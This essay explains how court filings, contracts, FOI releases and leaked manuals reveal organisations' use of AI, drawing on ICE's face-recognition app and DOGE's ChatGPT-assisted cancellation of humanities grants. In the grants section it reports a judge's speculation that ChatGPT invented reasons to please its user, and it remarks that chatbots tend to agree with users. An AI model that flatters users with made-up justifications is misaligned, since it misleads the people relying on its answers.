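# Court records, procurement documents, freedom-of-information releases and leaked manuals as evidence of how AI is used

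## What these records are and what counts as use

Researchers and journalists read court records, procurement documents, freedom-of-information releases and leaked manuals for clues about how organisations use artificial intelligence (AI), because they cannot watch the systems in daily operation. Hardly anyone writes these documents for that purpose. A lawyer files an exhibit to win a case, an official drafts a contract to buy software, and a manager emails staff about a new app. The evidence can be very good, but it is easy to read too much into it, mostly because the word "use" covers several different facts.

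The face-recognition app Mobile Fortify is a convenient example because many kinds of documents about it have become public. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, carry it on their phones. An officer points the camera at someone, and the app returns possible matches from government records. The public learned of the app in June 2025 from a leaked email, which showed that ICE had told all its enforcement and removal staff to use it on people they could not identify. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists that email and a February 2025 privacy form for the app in *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

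The email did not name the maker. In January 2026, the government officially confirmed for the first time that the technology came from NEC Corporation when it published its yearly list of AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. In the same list, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says the app became operational for ICE on 20 May 2025.

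A court case in Oregon revealed how officers used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify on the street. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes body-camera footage from a raid on farm workers, in which an agent holds a phone up to a detained man's face. An agent later says, "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him." An official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) testified that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

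The footage shows an agent scanning a man and getting no match, but not whose software it was. The supplier is in the government's list, along with the date the technology went live, but the list has no information about any scan.

### Five levels of use

It helps to split "use" into five facts, and to ask of each record which of them it supports.

| Level | What has to be true | Records that normally support it |
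|---|---|---|
| Sought | A body asked suppliers for the system | Tender, statement of work |
| Bought | It signed a contract or paid | Award notice, contract, invoice |
| Made available | Its staff could open the system and run a query | Licence activation notice, official AI inventory, instructions to staff |
| Used | Somebody ran a query | Log, chat transcript, footage, testimony |
| Relied on | Somebody based a decision on the output, at least in part | Testimony, case file, a judge's or official's written reasons |

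Evidence for one level is not evidence for the next, as a single purchase shows. In February 2026 CBP drew up a plan to buy fifteen licences for Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches a face against more than 60 billion images from public sources. CBP's *Statement of Work* (2026), which sets out what the buyer wants from the supplier, puts the total at $225,000 for a year, or $15,000 a licence. On its own, this document supports only "sought". Clearview was to invoice the full sum thirty days after the award, so a paid invoice would not show whether CBP's analysts had run any searches. Clearview also had to send proof of delivery with the invoice, such as a licence activation notice, which would support "made available". A monthly spreadsheet listing each user's last login, total logins and total searches, also required of the contractor, could support "used". But the required columns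 don't cover whose face the analyst searched or what the analyst did next, so even a complete set of spreadsheets would not show whether analysts relied on the results.

The levels don't always occur in order. ICE made Mobile Fortify available to its officers without buying the face matching from anyone. CBP runs the matching models with NEC as its vendor, and by DHS's account ICE has no direct contract with NEC. An employee who opens a free chatbot at work has also used a system that the employer never sought or bought. A claim about use should therefore name the body as well as the level. Some reports describe something short of all five levels. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face-scanning app. The report establishes a plan to make the app available to those agencies,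 but not that any of their officers have used it.

Reliance is the level people usually care about and the hardest to establish. In the Oregon footage, the workers were already detained and restrained when an agent held up the phone, so the scan cannot have been the reason for the detention. The woman with two wrong names is a clear case of use, but calling it reliance would require evidence that an officer held her, released her or opened a case because of one of those names. The best evidence of reliance from Oregon is testimony in which agents themselves connected a tool to a decision. Truthout reports that ICE agents testified they had chosen the place for the arrests partly by using another ICE app. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* names an app called Elite that agents described under oath in the litigation.

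### Who writes the records, and what happens if they are false

The four kinds of record differ in how far a reader can trust them, and most of the difference comes from the writer's situation.

Some papers from a lawsuit are stronger evidence than others. The complaint, which opens the case, contains one side's allegations. The lawyer who signs it vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can impose penalties for a baseless one, but nobody has yet tested the claims. Testimony is stronger because a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits perjury and can go to prison. The most useful papers are often exhibits from discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, because they include emails and logs created before the dispute began. In an opinion, a judge weighs both sides, but how firm the findings are depends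 on the stage of the case. In the Oregon case, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote on 27 February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns, but those findings are provisional because he was granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order ahead of the final ruling. Most filings become public on the docket, the court's official list for the case, within a day or so unless the judge seals them. Discovery material that neither side files usually stays private.

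In procurement, officials write the tender, or request for proposal, and bidders respond to win the contract. A tender states what the buyer wants, so it can hardly be false, though it can be inflated or vague. A bidder who lies to a US federal buyer risks prosecution or a suit for damages, but a hopeful description of a product does not legally count as a lie. This matters because most public-sector AI comes from private vendors and governments decide largely on what those vendors tell them, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of a form on which vendors describe their AI to government buyers. The tender is usually public from the start, because bidders have to see it, and the award notice is published later. The contract often becomes public only when somebody requests it.

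A freedom-of-information (FOI) request is a legal demand that a public body release its records. The records released are mostly emails, memos, forms and slides. Staff wrote them for colleagues and not under oath, and their main reason to be accurate was that the office had to work from what they wrote. Officials decide what to withhold under the law's exemptions, which in the United States cover trade secrets and some police methods. The rest may arrive months or years later with passages blacked out. Open-records laws also do not directly cover the private companies that supply the technology, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out, so a file that only the vendor holds may be unavailable.

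Leaked manuals and instructions come with no legal guarantee. The leaker decides what to pass on and when, and outsiders must first establish that the documents are genuine. They are useful because a company or agency writing for its own staff has a practical reason to describe the controls correctly. But a manual is evidence of what a system can do, and an instruction is evidence of what managers wanted, rather than of how much staff used the system. The ICE email of June 2025, for example, is compatible with thousands of scans that month or with very few.

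### Selection and the denominator

A use of AI leaves a public record only when something exposes it. For example, a person who has been harmed finds a lawyer, who discovers that software played a part, or a reporter happens to ask for the right file. Dull, successful uses leave almost no record, and the same is true of some harmful ones, such as when an applicant is refused and never learns that a model scored the application. Because of this selection, the recorded uses are not a fair sample of all uses.

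The other missing piece is the denominator, the total number of uses from which the recorded cases come. Take an invented chatbot with ten recorded misuses. If people have used it a thousand times, that is one misuse in a hundred, and its owner should probably switch it off. If they have used it a billion times, it is one in a hundred million. Now suppose that only one misuse in fifty ever leaves a record. Ten records then stand for about five hundred misuses, which is half of the thousand uses, or one in two million of the billion. In general:

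rate of misuse = recorded misuses ÷ (share of misuses that leave a record × total uses)

An outside reader normally has only the ten, not the other two numbers. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of records doubles in a year, misuse may have doubled, total use may have doubled, or twice as many lawyers may be looking for misuse.

The case of the woman in Oregon is listed as *Incident 1353* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Records of this kind are good evidence that something has happened, but weak evidence of how often. Even a hundred such entries would not give an error rate for Mobile Fortify without a count of scans. A single case can still refute some claims. ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which should be trusted over a birth certificate. If the testimony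 is accurate, the app gave two different names for the woman's face, which is enough to refute that claim.

### Where the method comes from

People were inferring hidden facts from public traces long before AI. An often-told example is that of Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. In the early 1950s, his colleagues there would not tell him which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. The candidates included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Alchian looked up which companies produced each one in a government yearbook, then got their share prices from a stockbroker. The Lithium Corporation of America's shares had shot up, while the others had barely moved. Alchian correctly concluded that the metal was lithium and circulated a memo, which RAND made him withdraw within days.

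The memo is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the exercise from newspaper price lists. Lithium Corporation rose from $5.125 to $8.875 in the two months before the American test of 1 March 1954, and finished the year at $28.75, a gain of 461 percent. The other producers in the comparison gained between 61 and 64 percent. Newhard also searched the newspapers for commercial news about lithium, but found nothing sudden enough to explain the jump.

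Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because the share prices of firms that large and varied would not move on news about one metal. A contract can have the same defect. A licence for a general-purpose chatbot fits so many purposes that it doesn't show which one the buyer had in mind, whereas a licence for a face-search tool at least narrows the possibilities. There is also good reason to prefer a document from the time to a later recollection, even a sworn one. Alchian, an honest witness whose conclusion was right, recalled the share price climbing to about $13 by the December before the test. The printed lists show that it ended that December at $5.125 and first passed $13 on 23 March, three weeks after the explosion.

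In the 2010s, scholars and reporters in the United States applied this kind of reasoning to government algorithms, using open-records requests to obtain the contracts and manuals for the scores that courts and police forces had begun to consult. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, invoke Alchian and distinguish evidence of *stated* adoption, such as procurement records and official inventories, from evidence of *revealed* behaviour, which consists of traces left by the use itself. They argue that stated adoption is a better guide to which models an agency has licensed than to which offices use them every day, but they grant that such records are more reliable and detailed than their own method of detecting AI-written text.

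Outsiders have few other sources on how AI is used. Query logs go to the developer that supplies the model or the deployer that puts it to work, and deployers seldom publish them. Outsiders also can't simply infer the uses from the product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that people who manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models have to look beyond the intended uses, and they find that developers document even the intended ones unevenly. This makes it harder to do post-deployment monitoring, which means tracking how people use a model after its release and with what effects. Occasionally a contract puts part of the log where the public can request it. If CBP went ahead with its purchase and Clearview kept to the terms, the agency has been receiving a spreadsheet of logins and searches on the first Monday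 of every month. The public can at least request that spreadsheet under freedom-of-information law.

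## What single lawsuits reveal: exhibits, testimony and chat logs

A lawsuit can reveal what somebody typed into an AI system, what came back and what the person did next, which a log of searches like Clearview's leaves out. An unusually well-documented example concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total, learned that the government had cancelled their grants. Two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, had run the selection. One of them, Justin Fox, had asked ChatGPT which grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

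The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued over the grant cancellations, as did the Authors Guild together with a group of grant holders. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Her ruling draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, most of which the government handed over only because she ordered it to.

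### What each kind of court paper is worth

Court papers fall roughly into six ranks, from weakest to strongest: an allegation in a complaint, a lawyer's statement in a brief, a sworn declaration, testimony under questioning, a document made at the time, and a judge's finding. The order is only a rule of thumb, and the grants case has exceptions at almost every step.

An allegation is something a plaintiff hopes to prove, and how much weight it deserves depends partly on when the complaint was filed. ACLS filed its first complaint on 1 May 2025, a month after the cancellations and before any discovery. The plaintiffs amended their complaints after discovery, and in the new version ACLS accuses DOGE of using AI searches to pick out grants by race, sex and other traits. Its lawyers had read the spreadsheets by then, so the allegation had far more evidence behind it than it would have had in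 May 2025.

A lawyer's brief carries more weight because the lawyer has to cite evidence for each statement, and the other side will check it. But a brief is not sworn, and its author chooses which facts to include. ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that 97 percent of active grants were gone by 3 April, which fits the exhibits. The government's statements were less reliable. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, as the full record of the decision. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. A lawyer's statement is most useful when it hurts the lawyer's own client. The government admitted in writing that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for a series of named grants, so that fact no longer had to be proved.

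A declaration is a written statement that a witness signs under penalty of perjury, so it carries more weight as evidence than an unsworn one. But lawyers usually draft it, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, declared that he did not recall discussing the substance of the cancellations on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. A claim not to recall something is almost impossible to disprove, especially when messages have disappeared.

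In a deposition, by contrast, the witness answers under oath to the opposing lawyer, who can ask follow-up questions. Fox conceded that he had never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI and was unsure how it interpreted the term. McDonald said that ChatGPT's reason for flagging a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant". Their lawyers would probably have left both statements out of a declaration. But testimony comes late, in this case about nine months after the events, and often from people with something to protect.

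McDonald also testified that he "was the final decider". On 1 April 2025, however, he had written to Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". McMahon believed the email, holding that testimony cannot create a genuine dispute when the documents clearly and overwhelmingly show the opposite. Courts usually trust a document made at the time over later testimony because its author was trying to get something done and was not yet preparing for a lawsuit.

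Documents can still mislead, and sometimes only testimony can correct them. The cancellation letters ended with McDonald's typed signature, but McDonald testified that he had not typed it and that DOGE staff presumably had. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that "We're getting pressure from the top". Fox's colleague Nate Cavanaugh later testified that no pressure had come from the White House and called the line a "time pressure tactic". An email is therefore better evidence of what its author wrote than of whether it was true.

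A judge's finding ranks highest because both sides have had a chance to attack the evidence. McMahon's is stronger than most in one respect, because she decided the case by summary judgment. A judge may rule this way, without a trial, only if no reasonable factfinder could see the important facts differently. But a finding still depends on the evidence in the file. In an earlier ruling in 2025, before discovery, McMahon concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. The file then contained no details of DOGE's role and nothing about ChatGPT, and she ruled the other way once she had the emails.

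An opinion can contain speculation as well as findings. McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and made up reasons to please him. She cites no test of this, and some of ChatGPT's answers were "No", but she may well be right, since chatbots tend to go along with their users.

### The prompt and the spreadsheet

NEH staff had already reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and similar topics as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those marked not applicable. He gave it the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

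Fox used the same prompt each time, which McMahon quotes in full as: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." ACLS (2026) gives one more sentence in its online list of exhibits: "Do not use 'this initiative' or 'this description' in your response."

Exhibit 11 is a spreadsheet that lists the descriptions beside ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how plastics companies got American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, on the grounds that the work celebrated the architecture and culture of the period, and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, with the explanation that "this initiative focuses on veterans".

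That explanation contains one of the two phrases that the longer version of the prompt forbids. The answer about plastics contains the other ("This description highlights"), ends with the hashtag #DEI, and runs to nearly 180 characters instead of 120. ChatGPT may have failed to follow its instructions, or Fox may have changed the wording as he went along, so that the quoted prompt produced only some of the rows. The spreadsheet is about as good as evidence of AI use gets, but it is still uncertain exactly what the model received each time. McMahon's account also names ChatGPT but not the model version. Anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise and see whether the answers were typical would need both the exact input and the version.

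### Reconciling the numbers

The published figures for the case do not agree, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,295 | Biden-era grants that Cavanaugh listed on 12 March 2025 | Attachment to his email to McDonald |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox put to ChatGPT | Exhibit 11, rows 2 to 1163 |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI and cancelled | McMahon's ruling, citing the list of terminated grants |
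| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists | McMahon's ruling, citing the lists |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived | McMahon's ruling, citing the lists |
| 1,208 of 1,220 | Notices to organisations delivered by the night of 3 April | Fox's message to McDonald |

Some accounts say that Fox submitted 1,163 descriptions, and others say 1,162. The correct number is 1,162, because the descriptions in the exhibit run from row 2 to row 1163. The higher figure probably includes the row of headings.

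"More than 1,400 grants" is a safe rounding of the 1,477 on the lists. That number also explains the plaintiffs' 97 percent, since about 40 grants were kept and 1,477 is 97 percent of the resulting total of roughly 1,517. Being on a list is not quite the same as being cancelled, however, because by Fox's own count twelve of the notices to organisations had not been delivered when he wrote.

Readers are most likely to misread the figure of 1,057. McMahon takes it from the list of terminated grants, not from ChatGPT's answers, so dividing it by 1,162 to get 91 percent does not give the share of grants to which ChatGPT answered yes. The list drew on more than one source. According to ACLS, Fox also marked every grant that NEH staff had flagged as DEI, which did not require ChatGPT. If, as a hypothetical example, 300 of the 1,057 came from the staff's ratings, ChatGPT would account for 757, or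 65 percent of the descriptions it received. Finding the real share requires counting the answers in Exhibit 11, which ACLS has put online.

### How much ChatGPT's answers mattered

Fox clearly used ChatGPT. The spreadsheet shows it, he testified to it, and the government admitted it. This evidence established the fact without a contract or licence, and a search of procurement records might have found nothing.

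For the grants that got a yes, there is also strong evidence that Fox based his decisions at least partly on ChatGPT's answers. He copied its explanations word for word into the lists he sent to NEH's leaders, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a single grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it, and kept the grant. He also defended particular answers. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. Asked why it counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

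It is much less clear that ChatGPT's answers changed which grants were cancelled. Of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, 1,057 were marked as DEI and about 420 were not. Only about 40 grants survived. If the survivors were all unmarked, as Cavanaugh's testimony suggests, DOGE cancelled every grant that ChatGPT marked as DEI and about nine in ten of the roughly 460 that it didn't. ACLS explains in its brief that, after identifying more than a thousand grants as DEI, Fox and Cavanaugh extended the cancellations to the remaining Biden-era grants that they thought out of line with the new administration's priorities.

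Some of the grants that ChatGPT marked "yes" would probably have been cancelled without it. Before his first meeting with NEH, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". McDonald, who did not know that a chatbot had written the explanations, used them to argue for sparing grants. In his email of 1 April he wrote that there was no justification for cancelling grants where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, apparently going by the label rather than the reasoning behind it.

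Officials who intended to cancel nearly all the grants used a chatbot to generate reasons for cancelling a large share of them. It would therefore be wrong to say that ChatGPT cancelled the grants, which is close to the headline version of the story.

The government's lawyers argued in its defence that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and that Fox had used the chatbot only to bring out context and inform the rationale. A version of this argument deserves an answer, particularly on the equal protection claim, which concerned sorting by race, sex and religion. Fox's prompt asked about DEI and mentioned none of these, but ChatGPT repeatedly replied with explanations about Black history or Jewish women.

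McMahon rejected the argument. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote, and she compared the argument to a comedian's old line, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She also pointed out that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from sorting by race and religion, had endorsed such answers in his testimony, and had typed words like "indigenous" and "homosexual" into his own search list. This seems right, because otherwise officials could easily escape the constitutional rule by passing a question through a chatbot.

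But the ruling is about responsibility, so anyone citing it as evidence of AI's influence on government decisions should not treat it as a finding on how much the software mattered. McMahon did not need to decide whether a given grant would have survived without ChatGPT, because it was unlawful for the government to act on the classification at all.

### Chats as exhibits

Fox's answers survived because he saved them in a spreadsheet. More often, the evidence is the chat itself, taken from someone's account or device. A 2026 Washington Post review found 12 cases with chat logs in evidence. That count is a minimum, since reporters can find only the chats in public filings.

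A chat log is direct evidence that someone used a chatbot. It preserves both the questions and the answers, usually with the time, and people often write more frankly to a chatbot than they would to a colleague. To show that the person relied on the answers, someone has to compare the log with what the person did next.

*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026), a decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, documents a company acting on a chatbot's advice. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio behind *Subnautica* and promised its former owners up to $250 million more if the studio did well enough. When it looked likely that Krafton would owe the money, its chief executive asked ChatGPT for ways to avoid paying. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found that the company then followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations, and that it broke the contract when it pushed out the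 studio's leaders. Because the company's actions followed the advice, the case is stronger evidence of reliance than a chat log alone. But the chief executive already wanted to avoid paying when he consulted ChatGPT, so he may have done much the same with advice from somebody else.

Two legal protections partly determine whether such chats reach a court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether chats with AI were protected.

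In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could have the resulting documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to others, including the authorities. He also found that the documents were not work product, because the executive's lawyers had not directed him to create them. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the company demanded records of this. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. He treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so he did not consider typing her thoughts into it to be disclosing them to an opponent.

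The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so the work-product rule naturally covered material she prepared for the case, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The rulings differ mainly on whether a chat with a commercial service counts as telling a third party. Neither binds other courts. For now, the chats that become public will probably be mainly those people had before they thought of a lawsuit or without telling their lawyers, and careful preparation by well-advised people will mostly stay hidden.

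### Why decisive facts often stay out

The plaintiffs in the grants case had an advantage that most people who challenge an AI system lack. The government had the inputs and outputs on file in plain English, and the dispute was over what officials had done rather than how the software worked. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and found that access to evidence often decides whether a claim can go ahead.

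The central problem they describe is that a court will order a company to open up its system only if the other side can explain why it needs access, but the facts that would justify access are inside the system.

In a 2015 California case, the defence asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample, often from several people, points to a suspect. The defence wanted to test the program's reliability. The appeals court refused, partly because the defence's own filing showed a good understanding of the method, and because patents and published articles already described it. Yet if the filing had shown less knowledge, the request would have looked unfounded. The court also relied on expert testimony and published validation studies, much of which came from TrueAllele's developer, who had a financial interest in the program.

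In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access to the TrueAllele code, accepting that a description of a method does not show how a programmer carried it out. The defence could point to FST, a different program based on the same kind of method. Independent reviewers had read FST's code and found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. This undocumented choice could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The reviewers could read the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in support of the program.

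Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and found that the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. Such a complete count is rare, although it covers only defendants who asked for the code and met resistance. The refusals prevented the defence from checking the code, but they do not show that the program was wrong in any of the 21 cases.

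A person may be unable to test a system even when everyone agrees that a court relied on it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had used a score from COMPAS when sentencing a man. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The state's supreme court held that this use was fair because he could see the score, check the answers that went into it, and point to studies that found the program reasonably accurate. He could not see how the program weighed the answers. The court required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. A defendant can read that warning to the judge, but he cannot use it to find out whether the problem affected his own score.

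Organizations can also keep evidence out by denying that the AI mattered. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the families of elderly patients allege that the insurer cut off payment for care using nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The company says the tool only informs the people who make the decisions, and that they use other criteria. Canada's immigration department made a similar argument in court about Chinook, software that its officers use when deciding visa applications, calling it a visual display of the applicant's information. But Cen and colleagues note that the display can include a risk score from a separate algorithm, and that officers can pick the reasons for a refusal from a ready-made selection.

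Such a denial may be true, since an officer can look at a score and ignore it. But the denial is also meant to keep out of the case the evidence that would settle the matter, such as how often staff depart from the software's output. Fox made the same defence with the phrase "intermediary step", and it failed because the plaintiffs had his lists and could see ChatGPT's sentences in them unchanged. With only Fox's testimony, McMahon might have had to leave the question to a trial.

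Companies can also refuse to disclose evidence by claiming it is a trade secret. This is a bigger obstacle when an agency has bought a system instead of building one, because the developer is then usually not a party to the lawsuit and has stronger protection against disclosure orders. Companies also cite their users' privacy, the cost of producing huge files, and their routines for deleting old data. Cen and colleagues list these arguments in cases including The New York Times's copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Delay also hurts the plaintiff, because the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model by the time an expert examines it.

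Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. With logs, permission to run queries and enough computing power, they say, an expert may learn as much as from access to a model's internals. The grants case partly supports them. The plaintiffs proved their case with prompts, answers and depositions, and the evidence on ChatGPT that McMahon cites came from the government's files and witnesses rather than from OpenAI. But the plaintiffs did not have to prove that ChatGPT was inaccurate in general. A defendant who says that a DNA program miscalculates has a harder task and may have no substitute for the code.

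Other facts go missing through carelessness or misconduct. The government's first 27 documents in the grants case included nothing about how the grants were chosen. If the plaintiffs had stopped at the temporary order they won in 2025, the case might never have revealed the use of ChatGPT. The deleted Signal messages cannot be recovered. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they had not discussed the substance of the cancellations in them, and McMahon declined to punish the government for the loss, mainly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages. That decision makes legal sense, but historians have only the senders' accounts of what the messages contained.

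Settlement skews the public record by removing some of the most informative cases. Cen and colleagues find that when judges have forced disclosure and it has exposed clear flaws in a system, the parties have often settled. The plaintiff is paid, the company avoids a judgment, and the documents usually stay with the lawyers. Published rulings therefore tend to come from disputes in which the evidence was uncertain enough for both sides to carry on, or in which one side, like the government here, was unwilling to settle.

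Judges can also keep documents from the public while a case continues. A protective order limits what the parties may do with material from discovery, and sealing removes a filing from public view. Both can be justified, because discovery forces people to hand over private messages, medical records and business plans, including those of people who have nothing to do with the dispute, and they would resist much harder if everything were published. A protective order can also lead to more disclosure, since a company with a genuine trade secret has less reason to refuse when only the other side's experts will see it. Settling can be reasonable too, because a sick patient may prefer money now to a precedent in five years. But these reasons rarely justify hiding the basic facts about how an organisation uses a system. A court can black out patients' names and still let the public see how often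 staff overruled the software.

In the grants case, the scholarly associations put videos of the depositions online, and McMahon ordered them taken down the day she received the request, according to NextShark's *DOGE’s ChatGPT-driven grant cuts put Asian American history at risk*. The plaintiffs objected that nobody had designated the depositions confidential and that the public had a right to see how a secretive body had worked. She rejected their objection in four words. Transcripts of the depositions were already among the exhibits, so the videos were not the only record of what Fox had said about ChatGPT.

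## Counting AI use across thousands of court files and official texts

The humanities-grants case shows in detail how two officials used ChatGPT, but it can't show whether that kind of use is common. To find out, researchers have to apply the same method to hundreds or thousands of records and count the results. Some classify judges' opinions by the part AI played in each dispute. Others test whether someone used AI to write a document, whatever its subject. Neither method counts AI use directly, because opinions cover only disputes that reached a judge, and text tests detect a style of writing.

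### What judges' opinions record

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's public archive of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They kept only opinions where a search term appeared in the first ten pages. Their last search, on 25 April 2026, left 727 opinions. One team member read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, dated 2006 to 2026.

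The team worked out seven topics by reading ten opinions at a time and revising the definitions over five rounds. They then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort the remaining opinions. As a check, two people coded a random 50 by hand, and the team calculated kappa, a standard score for agreement between coders:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

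A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The score for topics was 0.86. Because the opinions are spread unevenly across the seven topics, the coders would agree about a quarter of the time by chance, so 0.86 means that they agreed on roughly 45 of the 50 opinions. The scores were 0.94 for the kinds of AI system and litigant, and 0.84 for whether each party owned the AI, used it or was subject to it.

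| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% |
| Justice and equity (mainly discrimination) | 22 | 3.9% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.2% |

The paper also contains a second set of percentages, in which discrimination accounts for 4.7 percent. Those figures fit an older total of 469 opinions, with 127 on AI in legal proceedings instead of 217. The counts for the other six topics are the same with both totals, so the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

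Yu and Hutson compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database as it stood on 16 March 2026. Of about 988 incidents, 147 (14.9 percent) involved unfair discrimination or a system that worked worse for some groups than for others. That share is almost four times the share among the opinions.

Part of this gap arises because the two collections cover different subjects. More than half of the opinions concern AI in legal proceedings or intellectual property, which have little or no counterpart among the incidents. Without them, discrimination accounts for 22 of 207 opinions, or 10.6 percent. Another 345 incidents concern system failures or large-scale disinformation and surveillance, for which the researchers found no clear counterpart in court. Without those, discrimination's share of incidents rises to 147 of 643, or 22.9 percent. Discrimination is then about twice as prominent among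 incidents as in court, still a real difference but a much less striking one.

The count of 22 is also uncertain. A random sample of 50 of the 559 opinions would contain only about two on discrimination, so the good agreement score is almost no evidence of how well the model recognised them. The search would also have missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", as Yu and Hutson acknowledge. Scoring tools for jobs, loans and benefits often go by those names, so the true number is probably higher.

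### Why opinions follow the law

Even a perfect search might find few opinions about discrimination, because judges write about a harm only when somebody can sue over it. An Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, lets people sue a company that collects the geometry of their faces without consent. Of the 25 opinions about biometric identification, 23 involve privacy. Someone who thinks facial recognition works badly on faces like theirs has no similarly direct way to sue.

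A plaintiff who claims a violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection has to show that somebody intended to discriminate, which is difficult when a model produces the unequal treatment. Yu and Hutson make a similar point about employment law, but they overstate it somewhat, because the main federal statute also allows claims about a practice's unequal effects.

Many cases end before anyone examines the software. A user agreement may send the dispute to private arbitration, which normally produces no public opinion. Other cases end because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had actively spread content linked to terrorist attacks. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had caused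 harm. Near misses rarely appear in court files either, because a negligence claim usually requires an actual injury. Some plaintiffs with a good legal claim can't get the documents to prove it.

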